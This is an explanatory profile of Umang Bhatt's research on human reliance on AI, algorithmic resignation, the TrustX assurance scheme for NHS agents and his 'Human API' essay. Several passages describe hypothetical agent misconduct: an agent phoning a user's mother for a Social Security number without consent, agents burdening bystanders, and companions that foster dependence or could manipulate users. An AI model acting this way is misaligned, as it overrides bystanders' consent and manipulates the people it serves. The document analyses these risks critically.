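Sometimes they won't get better. Suppose that, out of 100 patients who will develop sepsis, a doctor working alone spots 80 and the same doctor using the sepsis model spots 86. A hospital that turns the model off to limit its legal exposure will miss six more of every 100 such patients, though it may still satisfy the regulator and protect its reputation.

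Bhatt and Sargeant don't answer this objection directly. Their closest response is to let the policy require AI help as well as restrict it. They would require it for staff who overestimate their own expertise, and they suggest nudging experienced doctors to look at a model's predictions as a check on overconfidence. They also allow that barring access is sometimes too strong and that a warning may be enough. They cite research showing that people who over-rely on AI often do worse than either they or the system would alone. But if a doctor with a model does worse than the model alone, letting the model decide would also fix the problem, at least where the law permits it.

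Bhatt's own work on Modiste had a better rule, which compares a person's errors with and without the model's help and hides the model only if hiding it reduces them. If the error estimates are sound, resignation on that basis can't make decisions less accurate. Two of the paper's triggers don't meet this standard. A model can be very unsure about a case and still be a better guide than a tired junior doctor, so a threshold on uncertainty alone will sometimes remove useful help. The other trigger, the law firm's rule, applies no matter how accurate the chatbot becomes.

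The objection has also grown stronger as models have improved. Most people in the question experiment were already better off with a language model from 2022, even one with sabotaged mathematics. Current models rarely fail at elementary mathematics, so a policy that learned in 2023 to hide the answers would now hide good ones. On accuracy alone, there are fewer and fewer cases for resignation. Other reasons remain that a count of today's errors doesn't capture, such as keeping a professional's skills in use or making sure that someone is accountable for the decision. Bhatt and Sargeant touch on accountability but don't discuss professional skills.

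### Machines that think with people

Both proposals deal with whether AI help should be available. In 2024 Bhatt joined a group of cognitive scientists who were asking what that help should be like. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue for "thought partners", systems that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share with users an accurate picture of the world. Bhatt was one of five equal first authors, along with Collins and Sucholutsky, who was then at Princeton. The senior authors included Weller, Thomas Griffiths of Princeton and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT. Griffiths and Tenenbaum are among the best-known advocates of treating human thought as a form of probabilistic reasoning.

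They propose building this understanding into the system rather than waiting for it to emerge from training on ever more text. The system would keep an explicit model of the user's beliefs and goals and update it by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever hypothesis best explains what the user has just done. In one of the paper's examples, a program called WatChat answers a programmer who is baffled by a result. It works out which mistaken belief about the programming language would have led the programmer to expect something else, then explains the mistake.

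Modiste has no such model. It represents a person only as a set of error rates, so it can show that someone does badly on biology questions but not why. The work with Collins, Sucholutsky and Griffiths gave Bhatt a way to represent the reason, whether a false belief, a different goal, or too little time to think. That work had begun earlier, with two 2023 papers on what a model can learn from people's judgments, including their doubts.

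Bhatt's older concern appears in the paper under the heading "infrastructure", meaning the rules and workflow around a thought partner. Collins and colleagues ask when a person should be able to consult the system, and whether the person or the system should go first. They suggest that if a doctor relies too heavily on the system, the hospital's software could send some queries to a human instead.

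Collins and colleagues argue for a position without new experiments, and they concede that no medical system yet meets their criteria. Their doubts about scaling alone have held up only in part. Language models have since become far better at planning, which the paper said they struggled with, though this doesn't settle whether they understand the particular person they are helping. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with that understanding would also be well placed to manipulate or spy on the person.

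### Harms that take months

Modiste's participants spent at most 40 minutes with it. Some of the effects that worry Bhatt would take much longer to appear, and he turned to these in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Most safety tests give a model one prompt and grade one reply. The essay gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply could pass such a test while the student slowly becomes dependent on the companion. Ibrahim, Huang, Bhatt and colleagues first circulated this argument in May 2024, in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*.

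The co-authors call these *interaction harms*. They fault existing tests for being static, assuming that all users are alike, and measuring what the model produces instead of what happens to the person. For instance, a test can flag a manipulative sentence without establishing that it changed anyone's mind.

Better tests would start from what users are trying to do, measure changes in their beliefs and behaviour, and choose a suitable way to involve people. Chat logs are realistic, but they raise privacy problems and make it hard to establish cause and effect. Controlled studies can establish cause and effect, but they are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap and allow tests that would be unethical on real people, but researchers have to check the results against results from real people. The most practical suggestion is to combine methods. Once an experiment has tied a pattern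 in a model's replies to a harm, developers can screen for that pattern with a quick automatic test.

### Advice to public bodies and companies

Bhatt's policy work is harder to verify than his papers, because the source for most of it is his own CV. The CV from late 2023 lists a talk that June to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. This matches UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2023), which records a private visit by the committee to Cambridge on 21 June. Bhatt also had a personal link to the committee through Weller, whom its chair, Lord Lisvane, named as a specialist adviser in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024). Bhatt therefore very probably spoke during the visit, which would make him an invited speaker, not an adviser to the inquiry. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023.

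Bhatt's other roles were ongoing. He says he began working for Accenture on its responsible AI strategy in January 2023 and joined the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability that April. In July 2023 he also joined the advisory panel of the Bourne-Epsom Protocol, a British project on AI in education, to advise on technical questions.

Bhatt joined the Responsible AI Institute as an adviser in October 2021 to help build a certification programme that could cover many AI systems. His slides list a 2024 paper, with Brogle, Sargeant, Weller and others, on a pilot of certification in the financial industry. His website also names the institute among the supporters of his research, so he has advised a certification body that helped to fund his work.

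## The Cambridge faculty post: the Trustworthy AI Lab and the debate on AI agents

Bhatt returned to Cambridge in 2025 to take a post at the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA). CHIA, CFI and a centre for the study of existential risk make up the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which announced Bhatt as one of six new faculty members. He also became an Official Fellow in Computer Science at King's College, Cambridge.

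At CHIA, Bhatt leads the Trustworthy AI Lab (TRACE), which combines machine learning with social science and the study of how people use computers. He named four incoming PhD students on his website: Drew Calcagno, Bernardo Villegas Moreno, Elaf Almahmoud and Noah Broestl. Weller co-supervises Broestl, and CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, co-supervises Villegas Moreno.

At least two of the four had substantial careers first. Calcagno is a former US naval officer who wrote AI policy at the White House and now studies how allied countries use AI for security. Broestl led safety evaluations for Bard, Google's first generative AI application, and works at Boston Consulting Group alongside his PhD. Villegas Moreno, who trained in sociology and data science, studies how using AI affects people's confidence, productivity and moral reasoning. Bhatt's interests have widened similarly, and CHIA's profile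 of him lists the loss of skills and the global deployment of AI alongside his older subjects of transparency and fairness.

### Cambridge and Abu Dhabi

Other evidence strongly suggests that Bhatt is still at Cambridge, although MBZUAI implies that he has left. It lists him as an Affiliated Assistant Professor of Machine Learning and describes his Cambridge job as a post he held "prior to joining MBZUAI".

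CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), dated 6 August, calls Bhatt Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI and a member of the centre's education team. MBZUAI's announcements also fit a second job there better than a move from Cambridge. On 19 August, MBZUAI (2026) named the 24 people who had joined its faculty since January. Bhatt isn't among them, but the faculty list on MBZUAI's *Machine learning research* page that month includes him, so he very probably joined before 2026. If he had left Cambridge to join, CHIA's description of him would have been at least seven months out of date. All seven "affiliated" professors in the August announcement also hold posts elsewhere.

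There is little later evidence. CHIA's *News* page had no notice of his departure by 22 October 2026, but research centres don't always announce departures. Most likely, Bhatt holds both posts, with Cambridge as the main one, and the MBZUAI biography is wrong.

### TrustX: a badge for AI agents in health care

TRACE's main public project is TrustX, a partnership to test AI agents for England's National Health Service (NHS) and for social care. An *AI agent* is software that pursues a goal with limited supervision. It might book a patient's transport and update their record, while an ordinary chatbot would only answer questions about transport.

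The partners launched TrustX at Trinity Hall, another Cambridge college, on 9 December 2025. "Deploying AI in health and care should be earned through evidence," Bhatt said in CHIA's announcement, which credits Calcagno and Shin Zert Phua, a master's student, with much of the planning. According to Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX* page, the partners divide the work as follows.

| Partner | Role |
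|---|---|
| Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS innovation network | Finds places to test agents |
| TRACE | Designs the trust model and evaluation methods |
| Responsible AI Institute | Develops the trust score and runs the badge system |
| The King's Fund, a health charity | Studies the effects on services, staff and patients |

CHIA also names NHS England South East as a partner.

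A supplier or hospital first declares what its agent does. Assessors match the agent to a set of governance controls, evaluate it on several dimensions and calculate a trust score. If they can verify the result, they may award a "trusted AI technology" badge, which the owner must renew. The partners plan to make the score open source. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025), the first deployments will be non-clinical, though the partners intend to cover clinical decisions later.

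The first site is Sussex Partnership, an NHS trust that mainly provides mental health care. Work there had begun by the launch, but the announcements don't specify which agents it involves or what would count as success. By August 2026 the Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* page described the health care version as "Live Now" and offered it to the institute's members. The page gave no scores, badge holders or findings from Sussex.

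The most detailed public document so far, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), describes a method for sorting agents by risk. The method scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is, how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone can undo its actions. Liu, Saxena and Asthana all work at the institute, but none belongs to TRACE.

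Apart from the adjustment for autonomy, an agent's worst score decides its risk tier. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk, a single 2 makes it at least medium-risk, and all 1s make it low-risk. Full autonomy, where the user can only watch, also makes it high-risk. Liu and colleagues treat an average of 1.5 or more across the twelve scores as medium risk, but this can't change the result, because any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3.

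This rule is cautious but coarse for a hospital. Regulated data scores 3, so an agent that books transport using patients' records would fall in the same tier as one that changes their prescriptions. A hospital would have to check the twelve individual scores to see which agent needs closer supervision. The method also rates what an agent could damage, not how often it makes mistakes. The evidence Bhatt asked for has to come from the later stages of the assessment and from sites like Sussex.

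The partners don't all stress the same goal. Hatim Abdulhussein, chief executive of the innovation network, says in Digital Health's *Initiative launched for the safe use of agentic AI* (2025) that TrustX will help the NHS "move faster, reduce friction", whereas Bhatt's earlier work recommends adding friction where people rely on AI too readily. Founders of companies that sell health care AI are helping to design the scheme, and the institute that awards the badges has also supported Bhatt's research. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to publish the failures as well as the passes.

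In Bhatt's experiments, prediction sets raised people's trust without making them more accurate. A badge will probably raise trust too. TrustX could check whether that trust is warranted by comparing the error rates of agents that earned the badge with those of agents that didn't.

### The Noema essay: agents that need people

On 5 March 2026, three months after the launch, the ideas magazine Noema published *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, an essay in which Bhatt discusses the people whom agents ask for help.

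Agents work with digital information and can't see or touch anything. An insurer's agent can open a claim after a car accident, but the customer has to photograph the damage. An agent that flags a possible neurological condition can book a brain scan, but the patient has to go and have it. The agent can then compare the scan with earlier images, order blood tests and book a specialist without asking the patient again.

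Bhatt uses the term "Human API" for the set of things an agent can ask of a person, by analogy with an application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from others. The start-up RentAHuman already sells this kind of help. Agents can use it to book someone to photograph a school building or report on the food at a new restaurant.

Bhatt's first worry is that people will lose authority while still appearing to be involved. For example, an agent might send a doctor to check for a fever instead of asking for approval of the treatment plan, so the doctor would supply a measurement rather than make a decision. Frequent requests can also make the answers worse. A content moderator with too many posts to check may start approving everything, and the agent will then treat those approvals as reliable.

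Much of the burden falls on people who never agreed to help. In Bhatt's example, your agent is applying for a credit card and needs your US Social Security number, but you are in a meeting. Your messages show that your mother has the number and usually answers the phone, so the agent calls her. "The agent optimizes not for consent but for latency," Bhatt writes, meaning it chooses whoever will answer soonest. Helpful people therefore get the most requests. Anyone who hacks the agent can also use it to approach the same people.

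Confirmation prompts also shift legal risk from developers to users. OpenAI's shopping agent, Operator, chose the goods but handed control back to the user for payment. A hiring agent might rank the candidates and ask a manager to approve the top one, leaving the manager to face any discrimination claim. Bhatt argues that agents ask for these confirmations "precisely to insulate their developers from consequences".

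That claim about motive goes further than his evidence. A prompt at the checkout also stops an agent from buying the wrong thing, so a developer who cared only about the customer would probably include one. Most of the essay's other cases are imagined. In a real one, a user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Such cases show that agents can impose on strangers, but not how often they do it or how much of a burden it is.

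### The remedies, and a test of one

Bhatt wants agents to log whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer, in a form that auditors can check. He would also limit how many questions an agent may ask people per hour, as software companies already limit requests to their APIs. He thinks people whom an agent has profiled should be told what it inferred and from what source, and should be able to correct or delete the profile. European data protection law requires notice when an organisation obtains personal data indirectly, but Bhatt argues that the law doesn't yet cover a bystander profiled by someone else's agent.

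He proposes that the developer remain liable when an agent asks for confirmation in order to shift the blame. He wants people hired by AI agents to know that an AI is directing them, receive a minimum rate and be free to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks. He also mentions algorithmic resignation, but fears that a market in human observers would take away people's choice to withhold their help.

Suppose a hospital applies Bhatt's hourly limit by letting its discharge agent ask staff six questions an hour. By 2:40 the agent has asked one nurse all six, mostly about which patients have packed and whose transport has arrived. At 2:45 it needs to find out whether a patient's legs are still swollen, which decides whether he can go home. It can either wait until three o'clock and hold up a bed, or guess. Bhatt writes that asking a person is almost always the safest option for the agent, so his limit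 will sometimes prevent the agent from taking it.

It may not protect the nurse either. If the hospital runs ten agents and they all tend to question whoever answers fastest, she could get sixty questions an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. Limiting the total questions each person receives from all agents would prevent this. The hospital could exempt urgent safety questions and require any agent blocked by the limit to stop and hand over the case.

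Bhatt's broader principle, that designers should take into account how much human attention a system uses, also suggests a better rule than a fixed number: the agent should ask when the answer would save more time on average than the question takes. Suppose a question takes the nurse two minutes and a wrong guess loses the ward an hour. If the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, a correct answer saves six minutes on average, so the question is worth asking. If the chance is 1%, the answer saves only 36 seconds, so the question isn't worth asking. The logs would help the hospital estimate these figures.

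A limit of this kind would not have helped the mother in Bhatt's example, since the agent called her only once. She needs the rules on notice and consent. Developer liability would be harder to apply in some cases than others. A doctor who has studied a plan before approving it has made a real decision and should answer for it, but a court can't tell from a log of clicks whether the doctor studied the plan or just pressed "yes".

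### Mistakes, beliefs and new tests

Three papers from the same period look at what people may lose by relying on AI, and at how to measure it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), on which Bhatt is the last of 17 authors, includes an analysis of 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Three language models labelled the incidents, and an incident counted as overreliance only when all three agreed. One author checked the labels. The number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, and they remained a sustained share of the total. However, the count depends on which incidents people report, and the criterion was whether people had failed to check an AI system properly, which isn't quite the same as relying on it beyond its abilities. The count also doesn't test the paper's larger warnings, that people may lose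 skills and that whole societies may come to think alike, which rest on argument and other people's studies.

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) define a problem and leave measuring it to later work. A person "offloads" a belief when a chatbot's answer helps cause it, the person acts on it, and it lasts. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks where to buy food, follows a chatbot's advice to try Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group. The example is weak, because shopping somewhere out of habit needn't involve a new belief. The definition is also inconsistent, since Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions and later allow that two may be enough. Testing the idea would mean giving some people a chatbot's advice and others none, then comparing their beliefs months later.

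Bhatt has made a similar argument about organisations. After the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he and Ariella Shulman of TRACE argued in *We Need to Talk About Institutions* (2026) that national computing power isn't enough unless institutions also keep control of their own standards of evidence and authorship. They call this ability "institutional epistemic resilience" and say their preliminary work suggests that adopting AI can damage trust inside institutions, but they give no data.

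In "The next Turing tests", an article published in *Science* in August 2026, Bhatt and six co-authors, including Collins and Griffiths, proposed broader standards for judging AI. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Bhatt and his colleagues would instead judge a system by whether it has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for its role (*diversity*), whether working with it makes people more capable (*partnership*), and whether its use benefits society as a whole (*systemicity*). As CHIA describes it, the article argues for what to measure rather than presenting measurements.

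The article probably grew out of a 2025 conference of the same name at King's College. King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* page lists two of the co-authors, Stephen Cave and José Hernández-Orallo, among the organisers. Three of Bhatt's students, Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reported more concrete proposals from the event in *From Imitation to Insight*, including tests of how efficiently a system learns in an unfamiliar setting and how much energy it uses for a given ability.

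The *Science* standards can also conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas. A writing assistant could therefore meet the partnership standard by helping each of its users, but fail the systemicity standard by making public debate more uniform. Someone would then have to decide which standard matters more.
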